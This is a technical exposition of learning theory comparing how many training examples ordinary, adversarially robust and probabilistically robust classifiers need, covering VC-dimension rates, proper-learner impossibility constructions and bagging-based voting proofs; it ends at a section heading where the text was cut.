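# How many samples probabilistically robust learning needs, compared with empirical risk minimisation and adversarial training

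## The three learning goals and what it means to compare their sample sizes

Probabilistically robust learning trains classifiers to stay correct under most small changes to an input, though not necessarily all. It lies between two older approaches. Ordinary training uses only unaltered inputs, and the resulting classifiers often fail when someone alters an input slightly, for instance by adding imperceptible noise to an image. Adversarial training, the best-known remedy, fits a classifier to the worst alteration of each training example, but it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robey, Chamon and colleagues introduced the intermediate approach in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). They argued that it loses less accuracy than adversarial training and requires less data, and proved that on some problems it needs exponentially fewer training examples. The meaning of this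 result depends on what it is to "need" a number of examples, which learning theory defines first for ordinary training.

### Ordinary learning and its rates

In binary classification, an input x, such as a medical scan, has a label y, which is 1 if the scan shows an abnormality and 0 if it does not. A learner sees N pairs (x, y) drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution. It then chooses a hypothesis from a hypothesis class, a fixed family of classifiers such as all neural networks with a given architecture. The risk of a hypothesis h is the probability that it misclassifies x in a new pair from the same distribution. The learner cannot compute this risk because the distribution is unknown, but it can count errors on the N training examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a hypothesis in the class that makes the fewest training errors.

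Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Valiant in 1984, defines success with two numbers, ε and δ. The learner's risk should exceed the lowest risk of any hypothesis in the class by at most ε. The learner may miss this target with probability at most δ, because the training set may be unrepresentative. The sample complexity of a class is the smallest number of training samples, N, at which some learner meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution. The problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero risk. The agnostic case drops this assumption, so even the best hypothesis may make many mistakes.

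Sample complexity depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of that set, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, a threshold t on a line labels x as 1 if x ≥ t and as 0 otherwise. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but for two points a < b, no threshold labels a as 1 and b as 0, so d = 1. Intervals, which label points inside as 1 and points outside as 0, have d = 2 because they shatter any two points but cannot label the outer two of three points as 1 and the middle one as 0.

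Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, set out the standard rates. Up to constant factors, the optimal sample complexity is

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable case, and

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic case.

The required sample size scales with 1/ε in the realizable case and 1/ε² in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, the learner can discard a hypothesis at its first training error. A hypothesis with risk above ε makes no errors on N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is tiny once N is several times 1/ε. In the agnostic case, every hypothesis may err, so the learner has to distinguish an error rate of 0.50, for example, from one of 0.50 − ε. An observed error rate over N examples fluctuates by roughly 1/√N, so N has to be of order 1/ε² to detect that difference. At ε = 0.01, the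 two factors are 100 and 10,000.

In the realizable case, any threshold that fits all the training examples lies between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Its risk can exceed ε only if no training example fell in the stretch of probability ε just to the left of the true threshold, or none fell in the matching stretch to the right. The chance of this is at most 2(1 − ε)^N, so 74 examples are enough when ε = δ = 0.05.

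A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, as ERM does, while an improper learner may output any classifier, typically a majority vote over members of the class. For example, the majority vote of the intervals [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3] gives the label 1 on [0, 1] and on [2, 3] but not between them, which no single interval does. In the realizable case, ERM has a guarantee of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, where the d term has an extra factor of log(1/ε). As *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) recounts, no proper learner can avoid this factor on some classes, and whether improper learners could was an open problem for decades. Steve Hanneke settled it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) with an improper learner that eliminates the factor. In the agnostic case, ERM already attains the optimal rate. Requiring a proper learner therefore increases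 the sample size for ordinary learning by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Three risks

To speak of robustness one has to fix the changes that a classifier should withstand. Call this perturbation set G, and write g(x) for the input that results when the change g acts on x. A common choice for images is to let every pixel value move by at most some small γ. For probabilistic robustness one also fixes a probability measure μ on G, for example the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1. The three risks of a hypothesis h are then

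ordinary risk: R(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ]

robust risk: R_rob(h) = Pr[ h(g(x)) ≠ y for at least one g in G ]

probabilistically robust risk: R_ρ(h) = Pr[ μ{ g : h(g(x)) ≠ y } > ρ ]

In each formula, the outer probability is over fresh pairs (x, y). In the last one, μ{…} is the share of perturbations of x that h gets wrong, and h fails at x only if this share exceeds ρ.

A single input shows how the definitions differ. Suppose it has 100 equally likely perturbations and the classifier gets 2 of them wrong, a share of 0.02. Suppose also that "no change" is one of the 100, so that the unperturbed input may or may not be among the 2 errors. For one input each loss is either 0 or 1:

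| | Ordinary | Robust | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input classified correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unperturbed input is one of the 2 errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robust loss is 1 because one bad perturbation is enough. The probabilistic loss is 1 at ρ = 0.01, because the share 0.02 is over the tolerance, and 0 at ρ = 0.05, because the share is under it. Training on randomly perturbed copies of the data averages over perturbations, which would give 0.02 here. This is a different objective because it counts 2 errors at each of 50 inputs the same as 100 errors at a single input, whereas the probabilistic loss at ρ = 0.05 is 0 at every input in the first case and 1 at the one bad input in the second.

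The lower right entry of the table looks odd because the classifier gets the actual input wrong and still has zero loss there. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this with a classifier whose region for one class has a thin spike reaching exactly to a data point of the other class. The point is on the wrong side of the boundary, but nearly all of its neighbourhood is on the right side, so the probabilistically robust risk is zero. The paper proposes a modified risk that also counts every input the classifier gets wrong without perturbation. Most of the sample-size theorems use the original definition, under which R_ρ can be smaller than R. The robust risk R_rob is never smaller than R if "no change" belongs to G, and it is at least as large as R_ρ for every ρ.

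The idea of tolerating a small share of failures is much older than its use in classification. In chance-constrained optimisation, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds applied to the scheduling of heating oil in 1958, a constraint has to hold with a stated probability rather than in every case. Robey and colleagues say they modelled their framework on this field, control theory and the smoothed analysis of algorithms. These fields share the premise that worst-case solutions perform poorly mainly because they have to account for a few rare events. For classifiers, Robey and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples, the perturbed inputs that cause errors, occupy regions of small volume.

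They also extend the definition beyond losses that are only 0 or 1, replacing the largest loss over all perturbations with the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. Bungert and colleagues identify u with the value at risk used in finance. For a 0-or-1 loss, u equals 1 exactly when the share of errors is greater than ρ, which gives the formula above. Robey's later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), identifies the values of ρ of practical interest as those close to zero, where the guarantee covers nearly the whole neighbourhood of an input.

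Setting ρ = 0 does not always recover the robust risk exactly. At ρ = 0, a classifier fails at x only if the perturbations it gets wrong have positive probability under μ. With 100 equally likely perturbations, the two risks agree, because each perturbation has probability 0.01. With a uniform measure over all shifts of length at most γ, however, any single shift has probability zero, so a classifier that errs only at one isolated point near x has robust loss 1 and probabilistic loss 0. In general, ρ = 0 gives the essential supremum of the loss, which ignores sets of measure zero and is never larger than the true supremum. Robey and colleagues remark that for rich enough hypothesis classes the lowest achievable values of the two risks can coincide. The difference still matters for proofs, because an argument that places errors at isolated points works for the robust risk but fails at ρ =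 0 under a continuous measure.

### Learners for the robust goals

Each robust risk has its own version of ERM, and both versions are proper learners. Robust ERM (RERM) picks the hypothesis with the lowest robust risk on the training examples, and probabilistically robust ERM (PRERM) does the same for the probabilistically robust risk.

RERM is the usual formal counterpart of adversarial training. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe it as a formalization of adversarial training, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, regards practical adversarial training methods as heuristics that implement it. Practice differs from RERM in at least two ways. Engineers look for a damaging perturbation with a few gradient steps, which may miss the worst one, and they minimise a smooth substitute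 for the number of errors. RERM assumes that the worst perturbation is always found and that the number of errors itself is minimised. This idealisation separates how much data a method needs from how hard it is to optimise, so a theorem about RERM provides little information about computing time. PRERM is also an idealisation. In their experiments, Robey and colleagues minimise a convex upper bound on the probabilistic loss instead of the loss itself.

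For the robust risk, the choice between a proper and an improper learner can change the number of examples needed by far more than a logarithmic factor. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, presents classes of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner, including RERM, fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that votes over RERM classifiers match the ordinary PAC rates. Sample complexity, as defined above, is the number of examples that the best learner of any kind needs, so a particular procedure may need many more. Adversarial training of a single model may therefore need more data than ERM even when the robust learning task does not.

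### Each goal has its own benchmark

The definition of sample complexity is the same for the robust goals, except that the matching robust risk replaces the ordinary risk, both for the learner and for the best achievable in the class. For probabilistic robustness, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, require that the learner's R_ρ exceed the lowest R_ρ in the class by at most ε. Adversarial robustness has the same requirement for R_rob. Each of the three learners is therefore compared with the lowest value of a different risk.

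As another example with thresholds, let x be uniform on [−1, 1], with label 1 exactly when x ≥ 0, and let the perturbations be shifts of length at most 0.1, all equally likely.

- The threshold at 0 makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, so the lowest ordinary risk is 0.
- Some shift carries every input within 0.1 of the threshold across it. Such inputs have probability 0.1, and this is the lowest robust risk, because moving the threshold a little protects inputs on one side and exposes equally many on the other.
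- At distance s from the threshold, a share (0.1 − s)/0.2 of the shifts cross it. This share is above ρ = 0.05 when s is below 0.09, and the lowest probabilistically robust risk is 0.09.

With ε = 0.01, an ordinary learner has to bring R down to 0.01, while a robust learner succeeds with R_rob at 0.11 and a probabilistically robust learner with R_0.05 at 0.10. The same data are realizable for the ordinary goal but not for the other two. Comparing the 1/ε rate of the realizable case with the 1/ε² rate of the agnostic case could therefore make robustness seem to require many more samples, when the difference comes entirely from the change of case. A fair comparison uses the same case for all three learners, either assuming for each that some hypothesis has zero risk of the relevant kind or making no such assumption for any of them.

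Separate benchmarks also limit what a smaller sample size can mean for security. A classifier that gets 2 of 100 perturbations wrong at every input has a probabilistically robust risk of 0 at ρ = 0.05, but a robust risk of 1, the worst possible value. Raman and colleagues describe the probabilistic setting in terms of a "lazy adversary", who draws one perturbation at random from μ and would succeed against this classifier 2% of the time. An attacker who can try all 100 perturbations succeeds every time. More training data would not help, because the classifier already meets its target exactly. If probabilistic robustness takes fewer examples than adversarial robustness on some problem, the learner has reached a weaker guarantee sooner, and the classifier is no safer against someone who searches for the worst case. Whether the weaker guarantee is adequate depends on whether the perturbations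 come from something like sensor noise, which resembles the lazy adversary, or from a determined attacker.

### Enough examples to learn, or enough to trust every training score

The phrase "how many samples" is also ambiguous about what the samples must achieve. So far the requirement has been learning, which means the output must be nearly as good as the benchmark. Uniform convergence is a stronger requirement. It holds at sample size N if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class simultaneously has training risk within ε of its true risk.

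Uniform convergence implies learning. Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the lowest training risk and h* the one with the lowest true risk. The true risk of ĥ is at most its training risk plus ε. Its training risk is at most that of h*, because ĥ minimises training risk, and the training risk of h* is at most its true risk plus ε. So the true risk of ĥ is at most 2ε above that of h*. The argument works for any of the three risks and is the traditional justification for ERM, RERM and PRERM.

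The number of examples needed for uniform convergence depends on the loss class. For each hypothesis, this class contains the function that equals 1 on the examples (x, y) where the hypothesis incurs a loss and 0 elsewhere. Since these functions take only the values 0 and 1, the loss class has a VC dimension. If that dimension is D, then order (D + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for uniform convergence. For the ordinary loss, D equals d, because comparing a prediction with a fixed label either leaves it unchanged or flips it. Learning and uniform convergence are therefore easy to confuse in ordinary classification, where each is possible exactly when d is finite.

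Under robust losses, D and d can differ, but they are equal for thresholds on a line. As the threshold moves from left to right, the ordinary, robust and probabilistic losses on any one example each change value once. For any of these losses, two examples therefore have at most two points of change and at most three patterns of loss, while shattering them would take four. All three loss classes have VC dimension 1, and ERM, RERM and PRERM all succeed on thresholds with the same order of examples.

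Finite perturbation sets are also manageable. With k perturbations per input, N examples give Nk perturbed points, which a class of VC dimension d can label in at most about (eNk/d)^d ways, where e is Euler's number. These labels determine the losses, so there are at most that many loss patterns. Shattering N examples requires 2^N patterns, which is possible only while N is at most of order d log k. Montasser's thesis gives this bound, due to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, for the robust loss. The same argument applies to the probabilistic loss at any ρ, because the k labels at an input determine that loss too. The factor log k is modest, since even for 100 perturbations it is below 7 in base 2.

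The bound is uninformative when the perturbation set is infinite, as it is for all shifts of length at most γ. D can then be arbitrarily large even when d is 1, and the sample size for uniform convergence grows with D. This affects how to interpret the 2022 separation theorem, in which Robey and colleagues count the examples needed for the lowest training risk to come within ε of the lowest true risk. Uniform convergence guarantees that these two values are that close, and their proof obtains its sample sizes from the VC dimension of the loss class. But this guarantee does not by itself bound the true risk of the hypothesis that a learner outputs, and a large D does not show that every learner needs many examples.

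Montasser's thesis describes a class of VC dimension 1 for which the robust loss has no uniform convergence at any sample size. RERM may fail on this class however much data it receives, but a different, improper learner succeeds with finitely many examples.

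## Adversarial training: failure of single models, and votes that match ERM

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed the class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner, including RERM, fails. They also proved that a majority vote over members of a class can learn robustly whenever the class's VC dimension d is finite, but their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d. This remained the best general bound until August and September 2026, when two papers reduced it to the ordinary rates.

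### Why a single model can fail

The construction uses standard perturbation sets, balls of a fixed radius around each input, but unusual hypotheses. Suppose three inputs A, B and C have balls that do not overlap, and all three have the label 1. The class has three hypotheses. Hypothesis h_A assigns the label 1 to every point except one in the ball around A, other than A itself. Hypotheses h_B and h_C are defined the same way for B and C. All three classify the unperturbed inputs correctly, so ERM reaches zero ordinary risk with no data. Under the robust loss, however, h_A fails at A, h_B at B and h_C at C.

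Now suppose the data come from only two of the three inputs, each with probability 1/2, and the learner does not know which two. If they are A and B, then h_C has zero robust risk, so the problem is realizable. A learner with one training example, say A, can exclude h_A but must choose between h_B and h_C. The other input in use is equally likely to be B or C, so the learner chooses wrongly with probability 1/2. A wrong choice fails on half of the data, so the expected robust risk is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

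To make a learner with m examples fail, Montasser and colleagues take 3m inputs with disjoint balls, all with label 1, and define one hypothesis for each set of m inputs. Each hypothesis mislabels one point in the ball of each input in its set and labels everything else correctly. No two hypotheses mislabel the same point. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs, so the hypothesis whose errors lie in the balls of the other m inputs has zero robust risk.

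Suppose the 2m inputs in use are chosen at random from the 3m. After m examples the learner has seen k distinct inputs, where k is at most m because examples may repeat. All k are in use, as are 2m − k of the 3m − k inputs it has not seen. An unseen input is therefore in use with probability (2m − k)/(3m − k), which is at least 1/2 because k ≤ m. Any hypothesis in the class fails at exactly m of the 3m inputs, and each of these is in use with probability at least 1/2. On average, at least m/2 failures fall among the 2m inputs in use, so the expected robust risk is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4.

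This average is over both the choice of the 2m inputs and the training sets, so at least one choice of inputs gives an expected risk of 1/4 or more. Let t be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8 on that distribution. Since risk is never above 1, its expectation is at most t + (1 − t)/8, which can reach 1/4 only if t is at least 1/7. A proper learner with m examples thus has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The argument does not depend on how the learner selects its hypothesis, so it covers RERM, minimising any substitute loss, and every other procedure that outputs a member of the class.

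The VC dimension is nevertheless 1, because the class shatters no two points. If both are error points of the same hypothesis, every hypothesis gives them equal labels. If they are error points of different hypotheses, no hypothesis assigns 0 to both. Any other point has the label 1 under every hypothesis. The robust losses are much richer than the labels. If the class contains one hypothesis for every subset of the inputs, instead of only for subsets of size m, its robust losses shatter all the inputs while its VC dimension remains 1. (The separation proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses a variant of this larger class.)

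A learner can still succeed on any one of these classes with many more than m examples, because it will eventually see all 2m inputs in use. To make the required sample infinite, Montasser and colleagues place groups of 3, 6, 9 and more inputs side by side, one group for each m, and combine the corresponding classes into one. Without a further change, a hypothesis built for the group of 6 would have no error points near the group of 3, so it would be perfectly robust there and a learner could choose it. They therefore make each hypothesis assign the wrong label, 0, to the inputs of every group but its own. The combined class still has VC dimension 1. For every sample size m, there is a group on which a proper learner with m examples has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so no finite sample size is enough.

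The construction relies on very large perturbation sets. Each ball needs a separate error point for every hypothesis that fails there, which comes to "3m − 1 choose m − 1" points per ball, or about 10 million for m = 10. With at most k perturbations per input, the same argument proves failure only for sample sizes up to order log k. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the sample size for proper learners must sometimes include a factor of at least log k, which matches the d log k bound for finite perturbation sets at d = 1.

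It is uncertain how far this explains the behaviour of real networks. The construction produces a gap like the one often seen in adversarially trained networks, which have low robust error on their training data and much higher robust error on fresh data. But a hypothesis with isolated errors at prescribed points is not much like a trained network. Montasser and colleagues also left open whether any neural network class of practical interest requires improper learning.

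### The 2019 vote and its exponential bound

In the example with three inputs, h_A, h_B and h_C each make errors, but no two of them err at the same point, so their majority vote labels every point 1. The vote has zero robust risk on every distribution over A, B and C, although it does not belong to the class.

Montasser and colleagues turned this observation into a learner for every class of finite VC dimension. Its sample size depends on a second measure of richness, the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. Inputs shatter a set of hypotheses if, for every subset, some input gets the label 1 from all the hypotheses in that subset and no others in the set. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set that inputs shatter.

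For thresholds on a line, d* = 1. Given two thresholds s < t, no input gets the label 1 from t alone, so two thresholds never produce all four patterns of labels. For intervals, d* = 2. Two overlapping intervals can produce all four patterns, but three intervals have only six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven pieces, too few for the eight patterns that shattering requires. Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 at d = 10. Some classes reach this limit, but many natural classes stay far below it. For half-spaces, which divide the input space by a flat boundary, d* equals d, and for feed-forward networks with threshold activations it is polynomial in d.

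The 2019 learner, in the realizable case, works as follows.

1. It runs RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is of order d. This yields a large but finite pool of hypotheses.
2. It expands the training set to include all perturbations of all examples, then keeps one representative of each group of perturbations on which the pool behaves identically. The result is a finite set, even if the perturbation sets are infinite.
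3. It applies boosting, a procedure that repeatedly increases the weight of the points that earlier hypotheses got wrong and adds a hypothesis that does well under the new weights. For any weighting, the pool contains a hypothesis with weighted error below 1/3, by the ordinary theory of VC classes. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen hypotheses are right at every perturbation of every training example.
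4. It thins the chosen hypotheses to a random selection of order d*, whose majority is still right everywhere on the expanded set.

The final vote is therefore robustly correct on the whole training set. That alone would not guarantee a low risk on fresh data, since the robust loss may lack uniform convergence. The guarantee comes from compression. The vote consists of about d* hypotheses, each of which RERM can rebuild from about d training examples, so some d·d* of the N examples determine the entire classifier. The remaining examples then serve as a test set on which the classifier makes no robust errors. If K examples determine a classifier and it is robustly correct on all N, its robust risk is at most (K ln N + ln(1/δ))/(N − K) with probability at least 1 − δ. With K of order d·d*, the required sample size is of order

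(d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The agnostic version first finds the largest part of the training set on which some hypothesis is robustly correct, then boosts on that part. Its sample size scales with d·d*/ε², up to logarithmic factors. In both cases the bound is exponential in d when d* is near its limit. Montasser and colleagues did not show that any class needs so many examples, and they asked whether a linear dependence on d was possible.

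Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a learner that is optimal for each combination of hypothesis class and perturbation set, and showed that their 2019 learner can be far from optimal. The number of samples the new learner needs depends on a hard-to-evaluate combinatorial dimension of an infinite graph. They conjectured that this dimension is never much larger than d, but could not prove it.

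Other researchers avoided the exponential bound by relaxing the goal. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, require the learner to withstand perturbations of length r, but compare it with the best hypothesis under perturbations of length (1 + α)r. This "tolerance" is a margin between two radii and has nothing to do with the tolerance ρ. Their learner runs RERM at the larger radius, then relabels every point with the majority label of the resulting hypothesis within distance αr. Relabelling removes isolated errors like those in the 3m-point construction. An error that survives it must come from a region that fills a certain minimum share of the larger ball, so a finite set of points in each ball is enough to detect it, and a bound of the form d log k applies. In the realizable case the sample size is, up to logarithmic factors,

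(d(log d + p log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where p is the data dimension. This is nearly linear in d but grows with p and as the margin α shrinks. Proper learners can still fail in this setting, even at VC dimension 1.

### Votes with the sample size of ordinary learning

Montasser removed the exponential dependence in August 2026, without a margin and with a simpler learner. The learner uses bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging runs a training procedure on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. For each voter, Montasser's learner picks a number t between N/4 and N − 1 at random, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. With order d* + log(1/δ) voters, the majority vote has robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/N in the realizable case, so the number of examples needed matches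 the optimal rate for ordinary learning. The dual dimension d* now affects only the number of voters.

The proof depends on whether we choose the perturbation before or after training. For a single RERM classifier, we train it and then find the worst perturbation of a fresh example. That perturbation can differ from one training set to the next, and the robust risk can stay above a constant however large the training set is. For a vote, we fix a perturbation first and then measure the share of RERM classifiers, over random training sets, that misclassify it. The vote fails only on perturbations where this share reaches one half.

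To bound the share, let φ(x) be the perturbation of x that the largest share of RERM classifiers get wrong. Because φ does not depend on any single training set, replacing every x by φ(x) turns the robust problem into an ordinary one, with a class whose VC dimension is still at most d. RERM correctly classifies every perturbation of its training inputs, including φ(x), so it makes no training errors in this ordinary problem. Known results for learners with no training errors imply that the square of the share, averaged over fresh examples, is at most of order d/N. The share can therefore be large for only a few examples.

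In the agnostic case, Montasser combined the new learner with the 2019 reduction, which adds a factor of log² N to the term in d. Hanneke and Shaeiri, who worked independently and published in September 2026, eliminated this factor. Write R* for the lowest robust risk in the class. For some universal constant C, their vote ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_rob(ĥ) ≤ R* + C·( √( R*·(d + log(1/δ))/N ) + (d + log(1/δ))/N ).

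Setting R* = 0 removes the square root and gives the ordinary realizable rate, while a constant R* gives the ordinary agnostic rate. The formula also covers the cases in between, so the 1/ε rate still applies when R* is no larger than ε, even if no hypothesis is perfect.

These rates are optimal among guarantees that hold for every perturbation set, because one possible set contains only "no change". Robust risk then equals ordinary risk, and the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply. In this worst-case sense, adversarially robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. The joined class on which every proper learner fails has d = 1, so a vote can learn it robustly from order (1 + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case.

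For some perturbation sets, robust learning can be easier than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2019, in which the class contains all possible classifiers on an infinite domain and the adversary can change any input into any other. Ordinary learning is impossible because d is infinite. But only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and in the realizable case a single example is enough to identify the right one. For some data distributions, such as certain mixtures of Gaussians, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. The 2026 theorems do not rule this out, because they compare the two goals on the hardest distribution for each.

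### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a variant of bagging that they call binomial bagging. It keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. In the exact version, RERM runs on all 2^N subsets of the training set, and the resulting hypotheses vote. There are far too many subsets to compute this vote, but using the exact version makes the proof in the realizable case short.

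The proof bounds the number q of leave-one-out errors. Example i counts as an error if the vote formed from the other N − 1 examples is wrong on at least one perturbation of x_i. For each error, we choose one such perturbation z_i, called the witness. The claim is that q ≤ 60d for every training set that some hypothesis fits robustly.

**Many subsets err often.** Half of all 2^N subsets omit a given witness z_i, and the vote without z_i was taken over exactly the hypotheses from these subsets. That vote was wrong at z_i, so at least half of those hypotheses, and hence at least a quarter of the hypotheses from all subsets, err there. This holds for each of the q witnesses, so a subset's hypothesis errs at q/4 or more of them on average, and it can err at no more than q. If f is the share of subsets whose hypotheses err at q/5 witnesses or more, then q/4 ≤ f·q + (1 − f)·q/5, so f ≥ 1/16.

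**Errors occur only at witnesses of omitted examples.** If a subset includes example i, its RERM hypothesis is correct at every perturbation of x_i, including z_i. So a hypothesis that errs at r particular witnesses must come from a subset that omits all r corresponding examples. The fraction of subsets that omit them is 2^(−r), which is at most 2^(−q/5) for any one pattern of errors with r ≥ q/5.

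The witnesses are q fixed points. By Sauer's lemma, which also underlies the d log k bound, the hypotheses can label these points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q ≥ d ≥ 1, so there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors.

At least 1/16 of the subsets err at q/5 witnesses or more, and each pattern accounts for at most a share 2^(−q/5) of them. Hence 1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5), or

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

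The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. At d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails there and for all larger q. The same calculation for general d gives q ≤ 60d.

This argument does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because it uses only one witness per example. Without the vote, a single hypothesis could err at a different perturbation for each training set, and there might be infinitely many such points. When the vote errs at x_i, a large share of the hypotheses err at the same point z_i, so we can count labellings of these shared points. Sauer's lemma then applies to the hypothesis class, which has VC dimension d, instead of to the robust loss class, whose VC dimension may be infinite.

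The leave-one-out count bounds the expected robust risk because, in a random sample of N examples, each example serves as a fresh test for a vote formed from the other N − 1. The expected robust risk of such a vote is therefore at most 60d/N. With d = 1, about 1,200 examples guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 0.05. The constant 60 is an artefact of simple counting, and Hanneke and Shaeiri did not try to minimise it.

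To turn the bound on expected risk into one that holds with high probability, the learner forms a separate vote from the first t examples for every t from about N/4 to N − 1, and takes the majority of these votes. If the final majority errs at some perturbation, at least half of the votes err at the same perturbation, so the final majority's robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of the votes. A concentration argument shows that this average risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/N with probability at least 1 − δ.

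When no hypothesis is perfect, the second step of the proof fails because RERM may err even on the retained examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare RERM with the best hypothesis for the full sample, which makes at least as many robust errors on the retained examples. Coin flips alone determine which examples are retained, so a hypothesis from a class of VC dimension d cannot err much more often at the witnesses of omitted examples than at those of retained ones.

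The majority rule also has to change. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the voters are wrong, so its error rate is bounded only by twice the voters' average error rate, which could double the unavoidable risk R*. The agnostic learner instead uses the share of voters that favour the label 1 as a score. It computes this score from roughly the first two thirds of the data and uses the last third to choose the cut-off above which it assigns the label 1.

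### When a single model is enough

Binomial bagging also helps to identify classes on which proper learning works. The relevant quantity is the projection number κ. It is the smallest whole number κ ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in the class, some single member of the class agrees with the majority vote wherever fewer than a share 1/κ of the collection dissent. If κ is finite, a learner can replace the vote by that single member. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the resulting proper learner needs order

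(κ·d·log κ + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable case, under any perturbation set.

Thresholds have projection number κ = 2, because a majority vote over thresholds is itself a threshold, located at their median. For the 3m-point classes, κ is at least the number of hypotheses. When all the hypotheses vote, at most one disagrees with the rest at any point, so the majority assigns the label 1 everywhere near the 3m inputs, which no single hypothesis in the class does. For the joined class, κ is infinite, which is consistent with the failure of every proper learner there.

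### The cost in training runs

Running RERM on all 2^N subsets is infeasible, but a random selection is enough. The vote at an input depends only on the share of hypotheses that assign it the label 1, so a sample of hypotheses has to estimate this share accurately at all inputs simultaneously. This is a uniform convergence problem with the roles of inputs and hypotheses exchanged, so the number of hypotheses needed depends on d* rather than d. Order d* + log(1/δ) random hypotheses approximate all the shares to within a fixed error. Montasser's learner runs RERM this many times. In the version by Hanneke and Shaeiri, each of the votes over the first t examples needs a similar number of runs.

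Ordinary learning requires much less repetition. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging with ERM reaches the optimal rate in the realizable case with only logarithmically many resamples, and later work reduced the number to three. Montasser proved that robust learning does not allow a similar saving in general. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with VC dimension d and dual dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls to RERM can fail, meaning that with probability at least 1/3 its robust risk exceeds 1/5 even though some hypothesis in the class has robust risk zero. The bound covers improper learners that combine the returned hypotheses in any way, but it assumes that the learner has access to the class only through RERM.

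The proof keeps the learner from finding the right hypothesis in two ways. First, the class is so large that, even after all the training examples, the few hypotheses that RERM returns almost certainly exclude the one with zero robust risk. Second, the proof splits the returned hypotheses into two halves and chooses two points, u and v, according to that split. At u, the first half assign the label 0 and every other hypothesis in the class assigns 1. At v, the second half assign 1 and every other hypothesis assigns 0. Each returned hypothesis therefore gives u and v the same label, while every hypothesis that RERM did not return gives 1 to u and 0 to v.

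A robust classifier must also label u as 1 and v as 0, but the learner cannot distinguish the two points. The domain consists of many blocks, each a copy of the same points in a separate random order, and most blocks do not appear in the training data. On a new block, the learner is wrong about half of the time, whatever labels it gives the two points. The construction provides such a pair for any set of up to d* − 1 returned hypotheses, so the lower bound applies only up to that number.

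| Learner | Goal | Examples, realizable case | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged ERM (Larsen) | ordinary | order (d + log(1/δ))/ε | order log N |
| Boosted vote of 2019 (Montasser and colleagues) | robust | order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors | order N^d |
| Bagged RERM (Montasser) | robust | order (d + log(1/δ))/ε | order d* + log(1/δ) |

The number of RERM runs, rather than the number of samples, can now be exponential in d. A class with d = 10 and the largest possible d* may require 2,047 or more runs, but they can all reuse the same training set, whose size is linear in d. For half-spaces, the number of runs is also linear in d. The runs are independent, so they can proceed in parallel, whereas each round of the 2019 boosting procedure depends on the previous rounds. In the realizable case, efficient robust learning is possible if an efficient algorithm for RERM exists and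 d* is moderate.

Adversarial training only approximates RERM, so it may leave errors at perturbations of its training examples. The counting proof assumes there are no such errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore leave open whether votes over adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training data while robust performance on new data gets worse.

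## The 2022 claim of an exponential gap, and what its proof shows

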